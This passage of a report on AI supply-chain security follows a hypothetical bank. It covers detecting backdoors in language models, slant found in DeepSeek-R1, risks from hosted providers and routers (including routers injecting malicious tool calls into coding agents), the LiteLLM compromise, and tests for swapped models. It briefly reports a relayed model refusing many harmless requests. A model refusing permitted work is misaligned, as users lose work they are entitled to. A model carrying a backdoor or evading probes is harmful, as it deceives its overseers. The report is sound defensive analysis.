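Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, assumes less. Models tend to memorise poisoned examples, so the scanner has the model generate text and searches the output for repeated phrases that might be triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, but it may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors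 in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model triggered by writing that showed an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the trigger. The test covered only the sampling step, on one unusual backdoor, so the scanner may still do well on fixed phrases.

For adapters, Lelle got better results with a detector that uses a set of test phrases. It caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms, even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger, and it worked on a larger model without adjustment. A second detector, which examined only the weights, separated poisoned and clean adapters perfectly on the small model, but its AUROC on the larger one was just 65%. Lelle tested both detectors on filters that choose between two labels, where an odd answer is much easier to spot than in free text.

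Some methods monitor the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes of a model's internal calculations that detected when it was about to switch to bad behaviour, with an AUROC above 99%. These probes work without knowledge of the trigger, but they were tested on models from controlled experiments, and an attacker who knew about a probe could train a backdoor to evade it. For agents, a company can instead inspect the commands the model issues. Haryati and Zychlinski cite a monitor that caught every tested use of another backdoor, with false alarms on 1.73% of harmless calls.

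### Slant without a secret trigger

A developer might also train a model to favour certain views or treat certain subjects differently, without telling users. Unlike a backdoor, this slant needs no secret trigger and appears whenever an ordinary user raises the subject.

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have affected the answers. The testers asked the model to write programs, and they changed details that should not have mattered, such as who the customer was. Security flaws appeared in 19% of the code when the request had no politically sensitive details, and in 27.2% when the testers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement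 that China bans.

The refusals were plausibly deliberate, because Chinese rules require AI services to uphold official values. The flawed code may well have been an accidental side effect of the same training, and CrowdStrike didn't conclude that DeepSeek had intended it. A company with an office in Tibet would be exposed to worse code either way. But if the developer intended the slant, nobody compromised a supplier, so it is a supply-chain attack only if the developer counts as the attacker.

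Slant is easier to measure than a backdoor once a tester suspects which subject is affected. The tester can send the same request many times, changing only the customer's name, and compare the answers. Choosing the subject is harder. Hughes and colleagues trained models to write negatively about one public figure. The strongest versions did so in 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed him, and in at most 3% of answers to other prompts. A bank that tested such a model only on questions about mortgages would probably have missed the slant.

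### The three questions for inherited weights

The people who could have planted a backdoor in the bank's assistant include the original developer, the contributors to its training data, everyone who fine-tuned, merged or compressed the model before the bank downloaded it, and anyone who trained an adapter for it. The publisher of the final version may have passed on a backdoor without knowing it.

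Loading the file does no harm, but the backdoor can affect anything that relies on the model's output. The effect is small if the assistant only drafts replies for staff to check, but if it can issue refunds or run commands, the attacker may be able to do those things too.

The bank is unlikely to notice a well-made backdoor before it does harm. Its fine-tuning will probably weaken a carelessly made one, but the bank won't know whether there was one to weaken. Its best chance is to test the final version of the assistant, after all merging and compression, with the same tools the assistant will have in use. That could expose a backdoor triggered by the tools themselves, like the one in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, but not one triggered by a phrase only the attacker knows.

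## Models called over an API: what the provider controls

The bank has no model files for its document summariser, so it doesn't risk loading a malicious pickle file, but it also can't inspect the model's weights for a backdoor. The provider can read every contract the bank sends and decides which model answers each request.

### What happens to a request

Suppose an employee asks for a summary of a 20-page loan agreement.

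1. The bank's program writes a request that contains the agreement, the bank's instructions, the name of the model it wants, and a few settings such as the maximum length of the answer. It attaches the bank's API key.
2. The program encrypts the request and sends it over the internet. The provider's servers decrypt it, so encryption protects the agreement from eavesdroppers on the way but not from the provider.
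3. The provider checks the key, records the usage for billing, and may run the text through a filter that looks for forbidden uses.
4. The provider's software passes the request to a machine that holds a copy of the model. It may add instructions of its own. The chat template, the tokenizer and the weights then do their usual work.
5. The answer may go through another filter. The provider sends it back with the name of the model and the number of tokens used, and may keep a copy of both the request and the answer.
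6. The bank's program displays the summary or hands it to another program.

The bank sends the request and otherwise controls only the first and last steps. It sends more text than its staff may realise. The weights don't change between requests, so the model has no memory of earlier ones, and the program usually sends the whole agreement again when the employee asks a follow-up question.

An answer from a hosted model is only text, so receiving it does not carry the risk of loading a pickle file, but acting on it may be unsafe. Programmers who use a hosted model to write code will run some of what it returns, and agent software may run a command as soon as the model returns it. The laboratory attack in *Model-as-a-Trojan* used downloaded weights, but an altered hosted model could return the same command.

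### What the bank gains and gives up

A bank that uses a hosted model doesn't have to worry about abandoned account names on a model hub, unsafe file formats or poisoned templates in a download. The provider can fix a fault in the model for every customer at once, which probably suits a small firm better than maintaining its own copy. But the bank can't fix the model itself, and it can't keep the old version if the provider's fix makes summaries worse.

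The risks of training also remain, because the provider relied on data, labels and software from other people. A large provider can probably afford to look for tampering more carefully than the bank could, but the bank cannot check whether it did.

The main new exposure is the data the bank sends to the provider. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service Anthropic introduced in September 2026 that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. If a provider doesn't keep the bank's contracts, an intruder who breaks in later won't find them, but one who is already in the system when a contract arrives could still copy it. The bank also has to trust the provider to delete the contracts.

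The API key identifies the bank in every request, so anyone who controls the provider's servers could change only the bank's answers. Malspark could find poisoned models on Hugging Face because the hub offered everyone the same files, but no outside researcher can examine what a provider sends to one customer.

### Outsiders, insiders and the provider itself

An outsider who breaks into the provider and uses that access to read the bank's contracts or alter its summaries has carried out a supply-chain attack, even by ENISA's strict test.

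An employee of the provider acting alone could tamper with the model without having to break in. This should also count as a supply-chain attack, because the bank still suffers from someone subverting its supplier without the supplier's consent. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, mentions an arrest in October 2026 over the alleged bugging of an executive conference room at OpenAI. TechSpot reported that the accused was an OpenAI engineer and that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November. Even if true, the accusation concerns listening to executives rather than tampering with a model, but it suggests why providers have to guard against their own staff.

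The provider may also change the service itself. Most such changes, such as a new version or a stricter filter, are ordinary business, and calling them attacks would make the term useless. But if a provider secretly altered its model to harm a customer, that would be an attack, even though nobody had compromised the provider.

| Who makes the change | What could happen to the summariser | Is it a supply-chain attack? |
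|---|---|---|
| An outsider who broke into the provider | Summaries leave out one borrower's penalty clauses | Yes |
| An employee acting alone | The same | Yes |
| The provider, openly | A new version writes shorter summaries, and some omit the penalty clauses | No |
| The provider, secretly and in order to harm | Summaries leave out one borrower's penalty clauses | Yes under the broad definition, probably not under ENISA's |

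In every row, the bank would have a summary without a penalty clause and could not tell from it who was responsible for the omission or whether anyone had intended it.

### The Mixpanel breach

In November 2025 attackers stole data about OpenAI's API customers from Mixpanel, an analytics firm, without getting into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI used Mixpanel to study how people used the website where developers manage their API accounts. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that the attackers got into Mixpanel's systems with a phishing text message.

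According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the stolen data may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers and operating systems, referring websites, and account or organisation numbers. The data did not include API requests, responses, passwords, API keys or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its other vendors. In December it clarified that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users.

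Mixpanel, a website analytics firm, was a fourth party to a bank that called OpenAI's models, and few banks would have thought of such a firm as part of their AI supply chain. The stolen data could help an attacker posing as OpenAI write a convincing email asking the bank's programmers for the API key, though it couldn't be used to alter a summary. OpenAI warned of this kind of phishing but saw no need for customers to replace their keys.

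According to OpenAI, Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI told the public the next day. A customer's staff could therefore have received fraudulent emails for more than two weeks before they had any reason to be suspicious.

### The intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said that its AI agents had used flaws in business software Anthropic bought from other companies to get into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salaries and job offers, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to the absolute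 minimum.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputed its importance. It said Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), the systems Cathedral reached held some business contacts of customers and partners and basic user account records, but no messages to or from Claude, source code for Anthropic's AI systems, or model weights. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed a fix.

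Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national-security implications, breaking some rules of the bug-bounty programme it was testing under, and not disclosing everything it had done. Outsiders can't settle these points yet. Chowdhary notes that nobody has named the vendors or the flaws. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the report for the *Washington Post* and thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) quotes him calling the risk from connected third-party applications a huge problem for everyone.

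This may not have been a supply-chain attack, even setting aside that Cathedral was testing by invitation. It would count as one if the agents first got into a vendor's own systems. If they only exploited mistakes in the purchased software, the case resembles Centreon's, in which attackers broke into customers' systems although nobody had compromised the company itself.

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the intruders reached customer records through third-party software or services, and both companies say the intruders never reached the models. This is mildly reassuring for the bank, since it suggests that providers protect the systems that run their models better than their sales tools. But these are only two cases, and the evidence about what stayed safe comes mainly from the providers.

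### Version pinning

Providers replace their models often, and a new version can be better on average but worse at summarising loan agreements. Many providers therefore offer a general name that leads to the newest version, and a name with a date or version number that is supposed to lead to the same model until the provider retires it. Version pinning means always requesting the dated or numbered name, which lets the bank test a new version on old contracts before it switches.

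To see what a pinned name covers, write the answer that the bank receives as

y = g(f(s, x; θ))

where x is the bank's request, s is any instructions that the provider adds, f is the architecture, θ is the weights and g is the provider's filters. Pinning is a promise to keep θ the same. It often leaves the provider free to change s and g, so answers can change even if the provider keeps its promise. The bank sees only x and y.

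The bank can't use a checksum to find out whether θ has changed, as a company that downloads a model can. The provider's reply includes the model's name, but the provider's software writes that name, and an intruder who replaced the model could leave the name unchanged. Getting two different summaries of the same contract doesn't prove that the model has changed either, because the software normally picks each token partly at random.

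Statistical tests on many answers can sometimes detect a swapped model. They would probably miss a change that affected only answers about contracts naming one borrower, unless the tester happened to use such a contract. Pinning a model version therefore helps against an honest provider's upgrades, by far the most common kind of change, but gives almost no protection against someone who has taken control of the provider's servers.

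### The US government's designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the US Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. This dispute was about limits Anthropic had placed on its Claude models.

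Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance inside the United States. In February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" instead, and it refused. On 3 March he determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

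The argument that the government won with on appeal appears in D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026):

1. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks, as the company admits.
2. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
3. A dispute had arisen over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation that was already under way.
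4. So the department could not be sure that Claude would work as needed.

Anthropic replied that the law was meant for hostile states and other bad actors, and that Anthropic was an American company with no ties to foreign adversaries. The dispute depended largely on the word "manipulate". The 2018 law that the appeals court was applying defines supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product for purposes that include disrupting or controlling its operation. Anthropic took "manipulate" to mean a hostile act, like the others listed.

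A federal court in California ruled first, on a parallel designation under a different law. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin found for Anthropic on all but one of its claims. She held that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation and saw no credible threat to national security. According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, the retaliation was for the company's public criticism of the government's position in the contract talks.

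On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean only skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. On that reading, the law applies to what Anthropic does, regardless of why. The majority also disagreed with the California court about the department's motive, holding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

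Judge Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been concerned with deliberate subversion by deception. She objected that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The September ruling stands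 until the court acts.

### Is a supplier's power over its own model an exposure?

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its models as a security risk. This seems right as a description of exposure, which doesn't depend on motive. The department relied on a model that a company outside its control could limit, and a refusal in the middle of an operation could do harm even if there was a good reason for it.

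But the same is true of every customer of every hosted model, because every provider decides what its model will refuse. If this power is enough to make a supplier a risk, Anthropic's competitors are risks too. The case for excluding Anthropic in particular has to rest on the other facts, mainly the refused contract term and the dispute over the operation. The two courts disagree about whether those facts justified the designation, and a definition of exposure can't resolve that disagreement.

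Anthropic's restrictions were also not a supply-chain attack, because the company wrote them into its contracts and openly refused to remove them. The department could therefore plan around them or buy from someone else, which it couldn't have done with a hidden change. Downloaded models also have restrictions trained into their weights, but those restrictions are fixed, so whoever holds the weights can test them and try to remove them by fine-tuning. A hosted model's provider can add new restrictions at any time.

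The dispute also put other customers at risk. A defence contractor that had built a product on Claude could lose the ability to use Claude in the department's systems, even though the model still worked as before. A bank can likewise lose access to a hosted model because of a dispute between its provider and someone else.

### Who could change a hosted model, and who would notice

The provider's management could change the summariser's model, and so could any staff who can alter the systems that run it and anyone who breaks into those systems. The provider's suppliers may also be able to. This list is probably shorter than the one for a model downloaded from a hub, where any stranger can upload files, but the bank can't see who is on it.

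A malicious change could reach every document the bank sends and every answer it gets back. An altered summary may do little harm if it goes to a lawyer who also reads the contract, but if a program approves loans based on the summaries, the attacker may be able to influence which loans it approves. The provider's servers can't normally reach the bank's other files unless the bank's software acts on the model's answers. The bank can limit the damage by removing customers' names before it sends a contract.

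The bank is less likely to notice an intrusion than if it held the model itself. It can catch gross errors by comparing summaries with contracts, but it has no weights, template or server logs to examine. It depends on the provider to detect and disclose an intrusion, and the Mixpanel case suggests that this can take weeks even when no one is hiding anything. If the bank keeps its own copies of requests and answers, it can later work out which contracts the intruder could have seen and which summaries to redo.

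## Gateways, resellers and libraries between the company and the provider

The bank's document summariser may send contracts to the model provider through an intermediary, as many companies' systems do. The intermediary can be a gateway, router, reseller or client library that passes requests on and returns the answers. Even if the provider is honest and well defended, an intermediary could copy the bank's contracts or alter the summaries.

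### What an intermediary does

A company that uses models from several providers has to manage several sets of keys, bills and request formats, and an intermediary can replace these with a single set. The intermediary can also switch to another provider when one is down, or pick a cheaper model for easy requests. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists similar reasons for using routers. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, notes that routers are especially common in regions where direct access is restricted, expensive or subject to quotas.

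*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how a router handles a request. If the bank used one, it would work roughly like this:

1. The bank's program encrypts a contract and sends it to the router, with a key that the router issued.
2. The router decrypts the request, checks the key, and chooses one of its own accounts with the provider.
3. It attaches that account's key, encrypts the request again and sends it to the provider.
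4. The provider encrypts the summary and sends it to the router.
5. The router decrypts the summary, records the usage for billing, and encrypts the summary again for the bank.

Both connections are encrypted, but the router has the contract and the summary in plain text. It doesn't have to break any encryption, because the bank's settings make it the destination.

| Intermediary | Who runs it | What it could read, alter or keep |
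|---|---|---|
| Client library | The bank, inside its own program | Everything the program can access, if someone puts malicious code in a new version |
| Gateway on the bank's servers | The bank, with other people's software | Every request and answer, and the keys to all the bank's providers |
| Hosted router | Another company | Every request and answer that passes through it |
| Reseller | Often a small firm or a stranger | The same as a hosted router |

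A request can also pass through several intermediaries. In Crosley's example, a developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller gets its keys from an aggregator, which uses the commercial router OpenRouter, which sends the request to the company hosting the model. Each intermediary can read and alter the request, but the developer knows only about the reseller.

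### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is open-source software for calling many providers' models in one format. Companies use it as a library inside their programs or run it as a gateway. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public index for Python software.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain how they think it happened. They are LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer.

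1. Attackers compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws.
2. LiteLLM's automated build system used Trivy without specifying a version, and so ran a compromised one.
3. All the steps of the build shared one environment, which contained LiteLLM's long-lived credentials for publishing new versions.
4. The compromised scanner could read those credentials, and the attackers used them to publish on PyPI.

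The attackers uploaded the packages directly and didn't put any malicious code in LiteLLM's main source code, so a company that reviewed the public code would have found nothing wrong.

Version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM had malicious code in one of the gateway's files. Version 1.82.8, which appeared 13 minutes later, also had a file that ran whenever any Python program started in the same environment, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and environment variables. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that the code took command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. If it was running on a cluster of servers managed with Kubernetes,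 it tried to read all the cluster's secrets and install a program on every machine to keep the attackers' access.

FutureSearch, an AI research company, discovered the attack because of a bug in the malware. The malicious file started a new Python program, which triggered the file again, and so on until the machine crashed. FutureSearch uses LiteLLM in its product, but this copy had come with a plugin for the code editor Cursor. A company could therefore have installed the malicious version without choosing to use LiteLLM.

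Sources disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, until PyPI quarantined them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. It also reports over 119,000 downloads, compared with 40,000 in InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026). PyPI's duration fits its own count better, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be about 3,000 a minute, and the normal rate for all versions of LiteLLM is about 1,700. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded it between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check whether they were affected, and that window covers both estimates.

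PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version. Companies that had pinned an older version were safe, as were those using LiteLLM's official gateway image, which also pins its versions.

The code that LiteLLM and FutureSearch describe stole credentials and tried to spread. It did not alter any models, so testing them would not have revealed the attack. Malicious code in a gateway could also have rewritten the models' answers, since they all pass through it, but there is no report that this code did.

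### The breach at Mercor

Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, confirmed a breach linked to the LiteLLM attack, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune reports that Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, according to TechInformed.

It is less clear what the intruders took. The Record reports that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, although another group, TeamPCP, reportedly carried out the LiteLLM attack. SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* mentions a published sample that allegedly included Slack data, but notes that nobody had explained how Lapsus$ got it. Reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and secret projects were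 also unconfirmed. Meta nevertheless paused its work with Mercor, according to a WIRED report cited in TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026).

Mercor's customers train their own models, but a library for calling other people's models still mattered to them because it had affected Mercor, which supplied their training data. The attack started with a security scanner used by a supplier of Meta's supplier.

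A company can also be exposed through a gateway that nobody has tampered with. In August 2026 LiteLLM disclosed a flaw that let any user with access to a gateway make it send the company's provider keys to an address the user chose. Crosley notes that every final release before 9 August was affected. This was an ordinary vulnerability, not a supply-chain attack, but it shows the risk of keeping all the keys in one place.

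### How often intermediaries tamper with requests

In April 2026, Liu, Shou and colleagues published the first large measurement, *Your Agent Is Mine*. They tested 28 paid routers from Taobao and other online shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. They sent a coding agent's requests through each router and, inside a sandbox, ran every tool call that came back. A tool call is a model's instruction to the agent's software, such as to run a command or install a package. They also gave the routers access to Amazon cloud credentials and a cryptocurrency key that nobody else had any reason to use.

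| What the router did | Paid (28) | Free (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Led to use of the planted cloud credentials | 0 | 17 |
| Led to theft of the planted cryptocurrency | 0 | 1 |

Two of the nine routers that inserted malicious code did so selectively. According to Crosley, one began only after the first 50 requests, and the other attacked only agents that ran commands without asking and were working on projects written in Rust or Go. A customer who tried either router briefly would probably have thought it was safe, and other routers in the sample may have had triggers that the tests never activated.

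An honest router operator can also unknowingly forward requests to a malicious router. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoy routers, and other people's services began sending traffic through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and received 99 credentials in 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking the user for approval, so an attacker who controlled the decoys could have run code on users' machines by rewriting a command.

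These figures describe the cheap end of the market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study excluded enterprise services. A bank is unlikely to buy access from an unknown seller on Taobao, but one of its contractors might.

In November 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, published a study of 20 relays, their term for third-party services that resell access to models. All of the relays had English websites and accepted cards or PayPal. Ten charged less than the official price and ten charged the same or more. The researchers asked each relay for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, and compared what they received with the official services:

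- **Answers.** The questions were ones that the official model usually got right and cheaper models tended to get wrong. Seven of the ten low-price relays and two of the other ten gave noticeably different results for at least one model. In the worst case, a relay's "Claude Opus 5" got 41% right, compared with 100% for the official one.
- **Malicious additions.** The researchers found none in 3,332 replies to requests about code and software installation.
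- **Tool calls.** Four relays returned tool calls although the request had forbidden them. This happened 30 times, 24 of them at one relay, and did not happen again in a second round of tests.
- **Billing.** Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. The researchers could confirm that one of the five charged for the extra tokens.

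The difference between the price groups could be chance (p = 0.07), and the relays were not a random sample. The researchers retested 35 relay-model combinations after 11 to 18 days, and seven had gained or lost a warning.

The lack of malicious additions is consistent with the earlier study, in which nine of 428 routers, about 2%, were malicious. At that rate, a sample of 20 relays would have roughly a two-in-three chance of containing no malicious ones. Wu and colleagues also didn't run any tools or send any secrets, so a relay that attacked only working agents would have looked harmless.

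### Testing whether a model is the right one

A reseller can increase its profit by answering with a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a service that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its answers matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Asking the model for its name doesn't help much, because the reseller can change the reply. The customer has to look for statistical differences in the answers.

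The rank-based uniformity test, from Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compares a service with a genuine copy of the model:

1. The customer sends an ordinary prompt to the service and gets one answer.
2. It has its own copy of the model answer the same prompt 100 times.
3. It scores all 101 answers by how likely the copy considers their words, and finds where the service's answer ranks.
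4. It repeats this for about 100 prompts.

If the service uses the same model with the same settings, the ranks of its answers should be spread evenly. If they bunch together, the model or its settings differ. The prompts look like normal use, so it is hard for a dishonest service to spot the test and behave well during it. But the customer needs the weights, so the test can't check a closed model like Claude. For two of the three models, it also almost never detected when the researchers substituted a version compressed to 8 bits.

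*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method for detecting swapped models that also works for closed models. It asks for random numbers, which language models are bad at producing. Each model produces some digits more often than others, for example, and a program learns to recognise such patterns from samples taken from a trusted source. In tests where 30% of the answers came from another model, IRIS detected the swap 85% of the time with 80 requests, and wrongly flagged an honest service 1.7% of the time. These figures cover only the 218 of 272 pairs of models that IRIS could tell apart well enough.

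The simplest case shows how many requests, or probes, such a test needs. Suppose the reseller swaps a share r of its replies at random, the test recognises each swapped reply with probability d, and it never mistakes a genuine reply for a swapped one. One probe then catches the reseller with probability rd, and n probes all miss with probability (1 − rd)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching at least one swapped reply, this has to be 0.05, so

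n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − rd)

If the reseller swaps one reply in ten (r = 0.1) and the test recognises 30% of the swapped replies (d = 0.3), the formula gives 98.4, so the customer needs 99 probes, which would cost very little.

### False alarms and honest differences

Real tests sometimes flag genuine replies as suspicious. If a test does this for just 1% of them, 99 probes of an honest service have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99⁹⁹) of producing at least one false alarm. The customer could reduce the risk of a false accusation to below 2% by requiring at least four suspicious replies, but the same 99 probes would then catch the dishonest reseller only about 54% of the time.

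The number of probes needed also depends on how similar the models are. Zhang and colleagues show that when many of a substitute's replies are ones the real model would almost never give, the number grows roughly with 1/r, where r is the share of replies that are swapped. When the two models' replies overlap heavily, it grows with 1/r², so a reseller that halves r makes the customer send four times as many probes. In simulations by Wu and colleagues where a quarter of the replies labeled GPT-6 Astra came from its cheaper relative GPT-6 Luna, their method raised a warning only 4% of the time.

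A bigger difficulty is that honest services run the same model differently. They may compress it, add instructions, penalise repeated words, or change the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. IRIS could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same open-weight model. The differences it measured were real, but don't show that anyone was cheating.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to allow for this. Their test uses a copy of the model to give each reply a score:

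z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Surprise here measures how improbable the reply's words are under the copy. A legitimate change of settings tends to shift the scores of all the replies together, whereas a swap affects only some of them. The test therefore adjusts the copy's temperature until the scores balance around zero, then counts the replies with z above 3. It raises an alarm only if they outnumber those the genuine model produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

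The test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. With 200 requests and 10% of replies swapped, it caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for less than $0.16 in API charges. In the settings where Mei and colleagues compared the two tests, the rank-based test caught no swaps when calibrated to tolerate the same honest differences. But their test has to allow for the right differences. When they left out word penalties in one setting, it wrongly flagged the model developer's own service 27% of the time. The test also requires the weights, and its success can depend on who runs the substitute. When the replies were long and the substitute was an earlier release of the claimed model, the test caught a 10% swap with 200 requests 69% of the time if one outside provider ran that release, but almost never if it ran on the developer's own platform.

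So a warning from any of these tests is a reason to question the reseller, but not proof of fraud. Through one relay in the November study, the model refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, which could result from an added instruction rather than a different model. Another relay, which charged the official price, sometimes returned an answer that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not been awarded yet and sometimes returned the correct answer. That is harder to explain unless some requests went to an older model, though Wu and colleagues couldn't identify which model.

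A customer could get better evidence of which model answered if the provider helped. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each model include a secret statistical pattern in the short reasoning summary it returns with an answer, so that an auditor can check for it. The pattern would authenticate only the summary, so the answer might still come from another model.

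### Fraud and attack

A reseller that swaps models for profit is committing fraud, but it isn't necessarily attacking its customers, because it usually wants the answers to be good enough that they keep paying. An attacker has a more specific goal, such as stealing the bank's keys or producing a summary that leaves out one borrower's penalty clauses.

To swap a model, a reseller has to receive the request in plain text, choose where to send it, and return an answer under the name the customer expects. The same access would let it copy the contract or rewrite the summary. A customer who discovers a swap should therefore assume that the reseller could have done either, even without any sign that it did. The swap also adds to the bank's exposure, because its contracts may go to a company it has never heard of and a model it has never tested.

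Statistical tests are much better at detecting fraud than attacks. Swapping models is profitable only if the reseller does it often, which gives the customer many chances to notice. An attacker may need to alter only one reply. If one reply in 100,000 were altered, the customer would need about 300,000 probes according to the formula, even if the test recognised every altered reply.

### What the bank is exposed to

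The operator of a hosted router or reseller could tamper with the bank's summaries, as could its staff, anyone who breaks into its systems, and every further reseller in the chain. For a library or a gateway that the bank runs itself, those who could tamper include the software's maintainers and whoever supplies their build tools. LiteLLM's users, for example, had no reason to know that their security depended on Trivy.

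A hosted router, like a provider, can access only what the bank sends it, unless the bank's software acts on the answers. A compromised library runs on the bank's own machines, so it can steal passwords without any answer from a model.

The bank would be unlikely to notice a router that only copied its contracts, because the summaries would still be correct. It has a better chance of noticing a malicious library, since outside researchers can examine the same package. However, FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware within hours partly because the attackers had made a mistake. If providers signed their answers, the bank could at least detect changes made on the way. Liu and colleagues found that no provider does this, so the surest way to avoid tampering by a router or reseller is to call the provider directly.

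## Models inside third-party software

The vendor of the bank's hiring tool chose the model that ranks applicants and decided where it runs. Some vendors ship the weights with their software, so the model runs on the customer's own phones, cameras or computers. Others ship software that sends the customer's data to a model run by the vendor or by a provider such as OpenAI. One product can do both. The hiring tool might use a small model on a recruiter's laptop to read scanned CVs and a large one on somebody else's servers to compare them.

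Weights shipped with the software work without a network connection and can keep the data on the device. They are usually stored as an ordinary file alongside the app's pictures and sounds, and the vendor can replace them by issuing an update. A model that the vendor's software calls over a network can change at any time, like the one behind the bank's summariser, but here the bank may not know who runs it.

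### How a model arrives without a purchase

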